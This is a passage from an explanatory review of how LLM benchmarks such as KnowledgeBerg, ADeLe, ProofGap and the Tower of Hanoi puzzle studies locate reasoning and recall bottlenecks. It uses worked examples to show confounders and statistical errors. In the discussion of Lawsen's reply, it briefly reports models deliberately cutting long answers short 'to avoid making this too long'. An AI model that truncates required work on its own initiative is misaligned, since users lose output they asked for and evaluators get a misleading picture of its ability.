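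Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed. This figure seems to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks (0.88), which is a different measure from accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so always predicting success would give 71% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

LURCH's gain of 0.58% and ADeLe's seemingly much more impressive predictions come from tests with different standards. LURCH's gain is measured against a regression that already includes the dataset each question came from. ADeLe's predictor isn't given that information, and its 20 benchmarks range from date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so it can do well partly by detecting that some kinds of benchmark are harder than others. Finding a bottleneck depends more on whether the ratings also explain why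 a model answers one item correctly and fails another from the same benchmark. The averages in the table don't separate this from differences between benchmarks.

### Volume and the claim to explain failures

Volume matters when looking for bottlenecks because its effect on accuracy can look like a lack of ability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an item that bundles ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get the whole item right only about 60% of the time, although no single addition is harder. They call this bundling "amalgamation" and say that benchmark designers often use it to make items more difficult.

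Knowledge width raises the same problem, since a question about 88 constellations bundles together 88 acts of recall, each of which may be easy.

Zhou and colleagues claim to give "causal" explanations by comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands. They also suggest asking what would happen if an ability were higher or a demand lower. That is the right question for finding a bottleneck, but their experiments don't change abilities or demands one at a time.

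Leaving out volume, atypicality and unguessability hardly lowers the AUROC, yet these three factors can predict a good deal by themselves. Much of the information they carry must also be in the other ratings, so predictive accuracy alone doesn't show which set contains the cause. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues suggest that fully controlling for the extraneous factors would take further analysis.

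Zhou and colleagues also tested predictions made by comparing abilities with demands directly. For each scale they calculated σ(ability − demand), which is close to zero when the demand far exceeds the ability, and averaged the results together with a term for guessing. If a shortfall in one ability usually caused failure, an average that gives extra weight to the lowest values should predict best. A geometric mean, which does this, had an AUROC of 0.74, the same as an ordinary average. A compromise between the two reached 0.76. These small differences give little support to the idea that one shortfall is usually enough to cause failure, though errors in the estimated abilities could be hiding such an effect. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for averages that give the lowest value even more weight.

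#### Puzzles, mathematics and science questions

The supplement uses the ratings to reinterpret several well-known results about reasoning. One comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Models did well on small puzzles but failed as the number of discs grew, which many people took as evidence that models couldn't reason. According to Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning demands stay moderate while volume varies widely, so the failures come mainly from volume.

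Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi could plausibly fall as discs are added just because the solution gets longer. The shortest solution takes 127 moves with seven discs and 1,023 with ten. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time.

But the ratings don't establish this explanation, because atypicality, attention and comprehension also vary widely between the puzzles. The moves in the Tower of Hanoi also build on each other, unlike ten separate additions. A solver who works out each move from the position left by the previous one must take 1,023 dependent steps, so reasoning depth grows along with volume. Whether the failures count as failures of reasoning then depends partly on whether "reasoning" means making a difficult inference or carrying out a long series of easy ones.

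Zhou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 61.8% on the easy problems and 13.3% on the hard ones. They attribute the drop to higher reasoning demands, although volume and atypicality also rise slightly. In both cases they compare the distributions of ratings and judge which change is important, but they don't estimate how much of the drop each demand accounts for.

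The ratings are more convincing as evidence against an explanation than as evidence for one. GPQA is a set of expert-written science questions that people often use to test reasoning, and GPQA Diamond is its harder subset. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning ratings are slightly lower in Diamond and knowledge ratings are higher. If the ratings are accurate, a need for more advanced reasoning can't explain why Diamond is harder.

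## Whether a falling accuracy curve identifies a bottleneck

In KnowledgeBerg, accuracy generally falls as each of the three difficulty factors increases. Zhang and colleagues sorted the English reasoning questions into bins and plotted accuracy separately for each of their 11 open models. Accuracy generally declined as knowledge width rose from 6–10 members to more than 50, and it was lowest in the widest bin. Accuracy also tended to decline as reasoning depth rose from two steps to four or more, and it was lower for questions with a higher Iceberg Gap.

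Zhang and colleagues interpret falling accuracy as a sign of completeness failures when width increases, application failures when depth increases, and awareness failures when the Iceberg Gap increases. They call these patterns "stage-associated bottlenecks" but caution that the analyses "do not by themselves isolate causal mechanisms", and they then run experiments with different prompts.

The caution is justified, because a falling curve identifies a bottleneck only if four things are true:

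1. Accuracy really falls as the factor rises.
2. The factor makes one stage harder and leaves the others unchanged.
3. Nothing else that affects accuracy changes along with the factor.
4. The stage that makes accuracy fall also causes most of the failures.

### Whether accuracy really falls

Zhang and colleagues describe the direction of the curves but don't report the number of questions or the margin of error for each bin. Such omissions are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

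The widest bin is probably small, since half of KnowledgeBerg's lists have 12 members or fewer. If 60 lists had more than 50 members, they would supply about 240 questions. For a model that answers 35% of them correctly, the usual 95% margin of error would be 6 percentage points. That calculation treats the questions as independent, but about four questions share each list, and a model that can't recall a list may get all four wrong. If the correlation between questions about the same list were 0.3, the margin would grow to about 8 points.

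The agreement between the 11 curves is also weaker evidence than it looks. All the models answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard lists in one bin would lower all 11 curves there.

Guessing has the opposite effect and can hide a real decline. Suppose every question has eight options. If a strong model's success rate without guessing drops from 50% to 25%, its measured accuracy drops from 56% to 34%. If a weak model's rate drops from 8% to 4%, its measured accuracy drops only from 19.5% to 16%. Both models lose half of their real successes, but the weak model's curve looks almost flat. Phi-4-mini, the lowest scorer in KnowledgeBerg's panel, averaged 16%, so its curve can show very little of any real decline.

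Some decline in accuracy with width and depth is still likely. MoNaCo's scores fell as questions required more facts, and LURCH's fell slightly with depth even after a regression adjusted for other factors. The size of the decline in KnowledgeBerg remains unclear.

### Whether each factor burdens only one stage

A wider set gives a solver more to do as well as more to recall. To count the constellations that depict animals, a solver has to make 88 judgements, even if the prompt lists every constellation. If each judgement is right 99% of the time, the chance of making no mistake is 41%. The chance of recalling all 88 constellations is the same if each is recalled 99% of the time.

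Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a list and asked them to write it in reverse order. The task required no recall, because the prompt contained everything the models needed, yet accuracy fell as the list grew. A benchmark designer who saw only that curve, and who associated list length with completeness, would wrongly conclude that the models lacked knowledge.

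Depth can affect recall in the same way. A question about constellations that depict animals requires knowing one property of each constellation. If the question adds that they must lie in the southern sky, the solver needs one more filtering step and up to 88 more facts. The Iceberg Gap is even less specific, because width and depth are two of its three components.

Recall errors and step errors compound in the same way, so the shape of the curve doesn't separate the two stages. The table shows three hypothetical models that must recall every member of a list and then judge each one correctly. All errors are independent.

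| Recall, per member | Judgement, per member | Accuracy at width 12 | Accuracy at width 50 | Accuracy at width 12 with the list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 54% | 8% | 100% |
| 100% | 95% | 54% | 8% | 54% |
| 97.5% | 97.5% | 54% | 8% | 74% |

The three accuracy curves are practically identical at every width, because accuracy depends only on the product of the two rates. Supplying the list completely solves the first model's problem but doesn't help the second. More questions or narrower bins would make the curves more precise but wouldn't show which curve belonged to which model.

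### What else changes along with the factor

An accuracy curve can fall even when width has no effect. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a benchmark's easy domain and 20% in its hard domain, whatever their width. If 80% of the questions in the narrow bin come from the easy domain and 20% from the hard one, the model's accuracy there is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20, or 52%. If the wide bin has the opposite mixture, accuracy there is 28%. The combined curve falls by 24 points even though accuracy within each domain stays the same.

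A change in the mix of domains can also hide a real effect. Suppose accuracy falls with width from 60% to 50% in the easy domain and from 20% to 10% in the hard one. If 80% of the questions in the narrow bin come from the hard domain and 80% of those in the wide bin come from the easy domain, overall accuracy rises from 28% to 42%.

KnowledgeBerg's domains range in size from 228 questions about time and the calendar to 1,234 about life science, health and food. Calendar sets, such as the months, tend to be short and familiar. If longer lists come more often from specialised fields, part of the decline in accuracy with width reflects how obscure the facts are. Zhang and colleagues released the questions, so other researchers could draw a separate curve for each domain, although some bins would then contain very few questions.

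#### Output length

Wider and deeper questions also tend to need longer answers. Zhang and colleagues capped answers to the reasoning questions at 512 tokens. A model that wrote out all 88 constellations could easily use more than half of this before it classified any of them. If it reached the limit before giving its choice in the required format, the scoring program would count the answer as wrong.

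Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured what such a limit can do. They gave the school mathematics problems in GSM8K to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning in a "thinking" mode. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model scored 93.1% when it answered directly but only 56.9% in thinking mode. It finished just 37.4% of its thinking-mode answers, and 99.0% of those were correct. When the limit cut an answer off, a program looked for a usable number in the unfinished text, and 31.8% of these were correct. The overall score is the average of the two groups:

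accuracy = share finished × accuracy when finished + share cut off × accuracy when cut off

Here that gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9%. A limit can therefore make accuracy fall even when the quality of the reasoning stays the same. For example, if a model gets 50% of finished answers and 10% of unfinished ones right, and it finishes 95% of shallow questions but only 60% of deep ones, its accuracy falls from 48% on the shallow questions to 34% on the deep ones.

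Qwen3.5-27B, which was also tested on KnowledgeBerg, lost even more in Nie and colleagues' test, scoring 95.5% when answering directly and 18.4% in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which mode they used, but Qwen3.5-27B was their most accurate model, so the limit can't have cut off most of its answers. They also tried several methods that allowed 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and none raised any model's accuracy by more than 4.35 points. So the limit probably wasn't the main reason for low scores overall, but it may still have steepened the curves if models reached it more often on wide and deep questions.

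*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows how much of a fall in accuracy can come from a limit on response length. It sorts the written reasoning of two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, by length. Accuracy falls by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens. Among the answers that the models finished on their own, it falls by only 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger, and the larger model's decline could be due to chance. This comparison probably overcorrects for the limit, because removing unfinished answers also removes many of the hardest problems.

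The required format is another possible confounder, particularly for weak models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested the same ability both by asking models which of two sentences was more grammatical and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. Models did worse on the explicit question, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. If following the format becomes harder as questions get longer, a weak model's accuracy may fall faster than a stronger model's even if its knowledge and reasoning decline no faster.

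#### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles seem to avoid the problem of mixed domains, because a researcher can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly far below their length limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. The researchers concluded that the models faced a fundamental limit on their reasoning.

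Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. The reply, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote, makes three main objections:

- Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but the original scoring counted every attempt as a failure.
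- Models sometimes shortened long answers deliberately. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- Listing every move is a test of execution more than of problem-solving. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. This test had too few trials to measure accuracy precisely.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs in a revised version. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the models' accuracy had already collapsed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

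The length limit is a poor explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 discs, but most models collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first mistake came early. It was usually within the first 100 of the 1,023 moves needed for 10 discs, and at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight. A model that had run out of space would have made correct moves until it stopped.

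However, early mistakes don't rule out a gradual build-up of small errors. If each move had a 1% chance of error, the first mistake would come at move 100 on average, regardless of how long the solution was. Shojaee and colleagues also set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which removes random choice from its output, and accuracy still collapsed. Random sampling therefore wasn't the cause, but a model can make small errors without it. A fixed error rate is still too simple an explanation, because a 1% rate would give a model only a 73% chance of completing the 31 moves of the five-disc puzzle, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every time.

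Later experiments varied the conditions separately. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. It still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer wasn't the whole cause. They attribute the remaining failures partly to limits in the model's reasoning. But the model still had to get every move right, so accumulated errors could also explain the failures.

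Their River Crossing results are more surprising. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed. The number of pairs is therefore a poor difficulty factor for this puzzle unless the boat size stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli separated the length of the Tower of Hanoi solution from the number of discs. They always used 10 discs but varied the number of moves they asked for, and they gave models a simple rule for choosing each move. They also shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as before, even though the models didn't have to discover a strategy.

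They explain the collapse by small errors in attention, the process by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its text. These errors add up as the task gets longer, and the model makes a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is

γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of ways an answer can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this version, with r set to 0.0001, with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100.

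| Length of task | Errors that add up to a threshold | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

The threshold formula predicts nearly perfect accuracy on short tasks followed by a steep drop, so accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. The formula fitted most results across eight kinds of task, while the formula for independent errors fitted poorly. This doesn't prove the mechanism, because a variant in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The threshold formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted once they told it which method to use.

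If the collapse comes from many small errors, correcting them along the way should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move went to a separate call to a language model, which was repeated until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Responses that showed signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, were discarded. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

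Their formula shows why voting is so effective. When a single call is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a p of 0.99, a single call per move would have practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The calculation assumes that repeated calls fail independently. The experiment also started with the task already divided into single moves, so it shows that models can execute a very long solution but did not test whether they can plan one.

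Voting doesn't work as well on Checkers Jumping, although accuracy collapses similarly. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the best strategy for both puzzles and measured the error rate at every step. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at any step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few. Repeating the call on those steps mostly produced the same wrong answer. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when it handled each step in a separate call, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%. Having it work out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagreed raised the rate to 56%.

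Two similar collapses therefore had different causes and needed different fixes. The hard steps in Checkers Jumping also differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine where a model will fail.

The problem size at which accuracy drops also depends on how much reasoning a model writes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. Average accuracy was 20.6 points higher with low reasoning effort than with none, and with medium or high effort the model was almost perfect up to a size of 1,024. At a size of 2,048, high effort gave 94% accuracy on the original problems but 65% on equivalent versions of them, although no answer was cut short. The test at 2,048 also changed how the problems were presented, so size may not be the only reason for the drop.

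### Whether the slope comes from the main weakness

A stage can cause the entire slope but only a minority of the failures. In the next example, a model needs both completeness and application to answer correctly, and the two succeed independently. The bins differ only in width, which affects only completeness.

| | Narrow questions | Wide questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness succeeds | 100% | 80% |
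| Application succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy with completeness repaired | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with application repaired | 100% | 80% |

Accuracy falls by 10 points entirely because of completeness, but on the wide questions, repairing completeness adds 10 points while repairing application adds 40. Application is the bottleneck in both bins, although a breakdown by width doesn't reveal this because application's success rate is the same in both. Completeness would become the bottleneck only on questions so wide that it succeeded less than half the time.

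The slope of the curve reflects failures that become more common as the factor increases, while other failures lower the whole curve. In this example, the model fails half of the narrow questions, so something other than width must be causing most of its failures. A designer can look for such failures by including questions that make almost no demands and measuring how often models still fail them. Every KnowledgeBerg question involves a set of at least five members and at least two operations, so even the easiest questions combine several possible causes of failure.

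### Whether listing a set predicts answering questions about it

Zhang and colleagues also compared completeness with accuracy directly. For each model and question, they calculated the F1 score for listing the set and checked whether the model answered the reasoning question correctly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.0023, practically zero. They infer that missing knowledge can't be the only source of failure.

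This result does not fit well with their explanation of the width curve. If wide questions were harder because models recalled the sets less completely, models should do better on questions about the sets they listed well. Either width affects accuracy mainly in some other way, or the listing score is a poor measure of the knowledge models use when they answer.

The correlation is based on 52,800 pairs of scores, from 11 models and 4,800 questions, so a small sample doesn't explain why it is close to zero. But pooling models can cancel out a positive relation within each one if some, like Mistral-Small-24B, are good at listing and poor at answering, while others, like Qwen3.5-27B, are the reverse. Across all 11 models, the correlation between average listing score and average accuracy is only about 0.04, so differences between the averages probably aren't hiding a positive relation that all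 the models share. The pooled correlation could still combine a positive relation in some models with a negative one in others.

Pooling questions of different widths can also hide a relation between how well a model lists a set and how accurately it answers questions about it. In the invented figures below, half the questions are about short sets and half are about long ones. Among both short and long sets, the model is 15 points more accurate on those it lists well. It lists 80% of the long sets well, perhaps because they are famous, but only 20% of the short ones.

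| | Accuracy when listed well | Accuracy when listed badly |
|---|---|---|
| Short sets | 50% | 35% |
| Long sets | 30% | 15% |
| All sets | 34% | 31% |

The overall difference is only three points, because most of the well-listed sets are long and questions about long sets are harder. With slightly different proportions of long and short sets, the difference would disappear.

The listing score also gives credit for partial lists, which may not help a model answer the question. If a question requires all 12 members of a set, a model that knows eight is hardly more likely to answer it correctly than one that knows four. Most models in the panel had an average F1 below 30, so many of the comparisons are between two incomplete lists. Other questions have a small effective width, so a model can answer them without being able to list the set.

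A more informative test would match questions on width, depth and domain, then compare a single model's accuracy when it has listed the entire set with its accuracy when it has missed at least one member. Even then, the model has probably read more about the sets it can list completely, and that could make the reasoning easier too.

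## Testing the parts separately: sub-questions and labelled errors

Researchers can test recall, one part of the task, by comparing how well a model lists a set with how well it answers questions about that set. They can also ask the model every part of a question separately, or read its wrong answers and label the error in each. The last two methods examine individual failures, which an accuracy curve can't do, but neither changes the original question to see whether the answer improves.

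### The compositionality gap

Someone who knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971 can say when the book's author was born. Language models sometimes answer both sub-questions correctly but get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

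The gap measures how often a model fails a question although it answers every part correctly. Researchers calculate it as a share of either all questions or only those whose parts the model answers correctly. If a model answers both parts correctly for 60 out of 100 questions, but gets only 36 of those 60 combined questions right, the gap is 24% by the first method and 40% by the second. The second is more informative, because a model that knows hardly any of the facts would have a very small gap by the first method.

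*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the second figure for newer models on four kinds of task, including questions about authors' birth years. The gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from having to answer immediately.

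Another part of the compositionality gap may come from unreliable recall. Suppose a model always combines two facts correctly but recalls each one only 80% of the time, independently on every attempt. Even after answering both parts of a question correctly, it will fail to recall at least one of the facts in 36% of the combined questions, so its compositionality gap would be 36%.

To allow for this, *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) required models to answer several wordings of each factual question correctly, as well as the sub-questions. The stricter test removed 15% to 44% of the cases that sub-questions alone would have let through. Three models with nearly equal scores for stable knowledge (88% to 90%) failed 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 of the two-fact questions that passed both tests. The samples are tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first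 and last results. Letting models write out their reasoning cut such failures to between a third and a fifth of their former rate.

### When a model fails the easier question

In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) used sub-questions to study explanations instead of single facts. Their dataset, DepthQA, has 91 complex questions about college-level science and mathematics and 1,480 simpler ones that lead up to them. For example, one complex question asks why neural networks train faster with one activation function than with others, and a simpler question beneath it asks what an activation function is. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the simpler questions and graded every answer from 1 to 5.

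For each complex question, Ko and colleagues calculated

forward discrepancy = max(0, (average score on its simpler questions − its own score) / 4)

If a model averages 4.5 on the simpler questions and scores 2.5 on the complex one, the forward discrepancy is 0.5. Backward discrepancy is positive when the model scores lower on a simpler question than it averages on the complex questions that depend on it.

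Llama 3 8B had a forward discrepancy in 41% of the cases examined and a backward discrepancy in 23%. The backward discrepancies were larger on average. In one case, models explained well why continued fractions matter for describing mathematical tangles, but couldn't explain how to construct the tangle for a given number. A model can evidently answer a complex question well without mastering everything the question's designer treated as a prerequisite.

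Averaging can also hide a weak part. If four simpler questions score 5, 5, 5 and 2, the average is 4.25, so a poor answer to the complex question counts as a failure to combine knowledge, even though the cause may have been the model's weakness on the fourth part.

### Single steps of a proof

A proof checker can score the parts of a mathematical argument more exactly than a model grading explanations. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) introduced *ProofGap*, a benchmark built from the worked solutions to 3,015 exercises in a textbook of mathematical analysis. They divided the solutions into 26,116 gaps, an average of 8.66 per exercise. For each gap, a model receives the statement to prove, the relevant assumptions and the results of earlier steps, and must write a proof that the checker Lean accepts. In a separate test, the model must prove the whole exercise without intermediate results.

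Xie and colleagues allowed eight attempts at each gap and each exercise. The table gives results for 280 gaps, chosen to balance topics and proof lengths, and the 280 exercises they came from.

| Model | Gaps filled | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
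| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

How well a model fills gaps is a poor guide to how many whole exercises it can prove. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 filled the same number of gaps, but GPT-5.6-sol proved 60 exercises and Claude proved 39. Goedel-Prover, a small model trained for formal proofs, filled far fewer gaps than GLM-5.2 but proved more exercises. On integrals, GPT-5.6-sol filled 90% of the gaps but proved 2.5% of the exercises.

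A model filling gaps has less planning to do, because the textbook's solution has already chosen the steps, but compounding errors could explain much of the difference between the columns. If a model filled each gap independently with probability 0.88, it would fill all nine gaps of a typical exercise only about 32% of the time. The token limit and the number of attempts also favoured the gaps. A proof of a whole exercise had to fit into the same 8,192 tokens as a proof of a single gap, and a model had 72 attempts at the parts of a nine-gap exercise but only eight at the whole.

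The small specialised models had different results on the full benchmark. Goedel-Prover, the best of the three, filled 35.4% of all the gaps and proved 4.3% of the exercises. In the exercises it failed, it filled 29% of the gaps on average, and it filled at least three quarters of them in only 5% of those exercises. So when it failed a whole exercise, it usually failed many of the single steps too. In the exercises it proved, it filled only 75% of the gaps on average. It must have proved some exercises by another route or, within a complete argument, proved steps that it couldn't prove separately.

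### What "missing knowledge" means

A wrong answer to a factual sub-question is similarly ambiguous, because the model may lack the fact or may have it stored but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these two possibilities for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using more than 4 million responses from 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, usually about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In a second test, they replaced the last sentence with a question. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers the model gave without written reasoning were correct on either test.

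A fact counted as known only if the model correctly answered four ordinary questions about it without the surrounding text. Two questions asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% even after reasoning. Most of their errors were on facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show that this was also true of obscure facts.

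| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Part of this contrast may come from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if it passes either of two easy tests, but it must pass all four harder ones to count as known. The definitions can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 recalled only 83% of its stored facts when the questions were in the original direction. Some facts may also count as stored because the surrounding text helped the model infer them, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

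These results weaken the case that a width effect comes from missing knowledge. Suppose a model has stored 97% of the members of every list but can recall only 85% when asked, and that its failures are independent. It would have stored every member of 69% of 12-member lists but could recall every member of only 14%. For 50-member lists, the figures are 22% and 0.03%. Accuracy on questions that need the full list would fall steeply with width, mostly because retrieval fails. More training data may help if the model never learned the facts, but it may only need to reason longer if it can't retrieve them. In the thinking-optimised models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

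Weaker models may still fail because they don't know the facts. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is also in KnowledgeBerg's main panel, hadn't stored 23% of the Wikipedia facts, and the 1-billion-parameter version hadn't stored 85%. KnowledgeBerg's lists may be more obscure than these facts, so the percentages don't apply directly to them.

### Labelling wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues read 100 of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to KnowledgeBerg's reasoning questions and gave each error exactly one label. They drew the answers at random from the test in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

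| Label | What went wrong | Share of errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model lacked, left out or misstated members of the set | 42% | 32–52% |
| Application | It identified the relevant facts but used them wrongly, for instance by miscounting | 38% | 28–48% |
| Awareness | It didn't recognise which facts it needed | 17% | 10–24% |
| Artefact | Its answer was badly formed or unreadable | 3% | 1–8% |

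Completeness errors make up 42% of the sample of 100, so their interval has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. They lead application errors by four points, but the margin on that difference is about 18 points, so the sample doesn't show which is more common. Awareness errors seem rarer than either. These margins cover only sampling error. Zhang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between labellers, so unreliable labels could add uncertainty that the intervals don't include.

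The completeness label also combines causes that Calderon and colleagues separate. A model that leaves out 28 constellations may never have learned them, may have failed to retrieve them, or may have stopped listing too soon.

#### One label for each error

Each error has only one label, so when a model leaves out constellations and then miscounts the ones it has listed, the labeller has to choose between the two mistakes. The percentages therefore may not rank the bottlenecks correctly. Gemini 3 Flash got about 35% of the questions wrong, and 42% of those errors were labelled as completeness errors. Fixing completeness would raise accuracy by about 15 points only if nothing else was wrong with those answers.

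In the invented example below, 20 out of 100 errors come only from missing facts, 20 only from faulty reasoning, 40 from both and 20 from something else. One labeller always chooses the earliest fault and another always chooses the latest.

| | Errors labelled by earliest fault | Errors labelled by latest fault | Errors corrected by repairing this stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 60 | 20 | 20 |
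| Application | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The two labellers would name different stages as the bottleneck, and both would be wrong, because repairing either stage alone corrects only 20 errors, while repairing both corrects 80. If each error gets a single label, there is no way to record that many errors need both repairs.

Allowing each error to have several labels keeps more of the information. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of models that search documents in several rounds, reports that in 87.3% of wrong answers the model had found the evidence for the final answer but failed to use it correctly. In 58.6% of wrong answers, the model failed to combine evidence it already had. The two figures add up to more than 100% because an error can have both labels.

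Counting every fault has the opposite problem, since an early mistake may cause later ones. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the first required fact that a model's reasoning failed to support from any failures after it. Feng and colleagues first asked each model for the facts separately, then gave it the ones it didn't know and tested it on questions about Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. First failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all required facts, depending on the subject, and later failures made up 7.6% to 32.2%. Some of the first failures involved facts that the model had known when asked separately. Feng and colleagues attribute the later failures to the first, which is plausible in a chain of reasoning, but the order alone doesn't prove it.

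Automating the labels allows larger samples but doesn't solve these problems. In *StressEval*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 examine its own wrong answers and assign each a root cause and a "bottleneck step". This is the step where that answer appears to go wrong, and it may not be the bottleneck for the benchmark as a whole.

### Failures that happen together

A model can fail both a sub-question and the whole question without one failure causing the other, because something else may make both harder. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions concern obscure topics. On these, a model fails a certain sub-question 60% of the time and the whole question 60% of the time, independently. On familiar topics, both rates are 20%. Over the whole benchmark, the model fails 50% of the questions whose sub-question it failed, but only 33% of the others. This gap comes entirely from the mix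 of topics, since within each kind of topic, failing the sub-question has no effect on the chance of failing the whole question.

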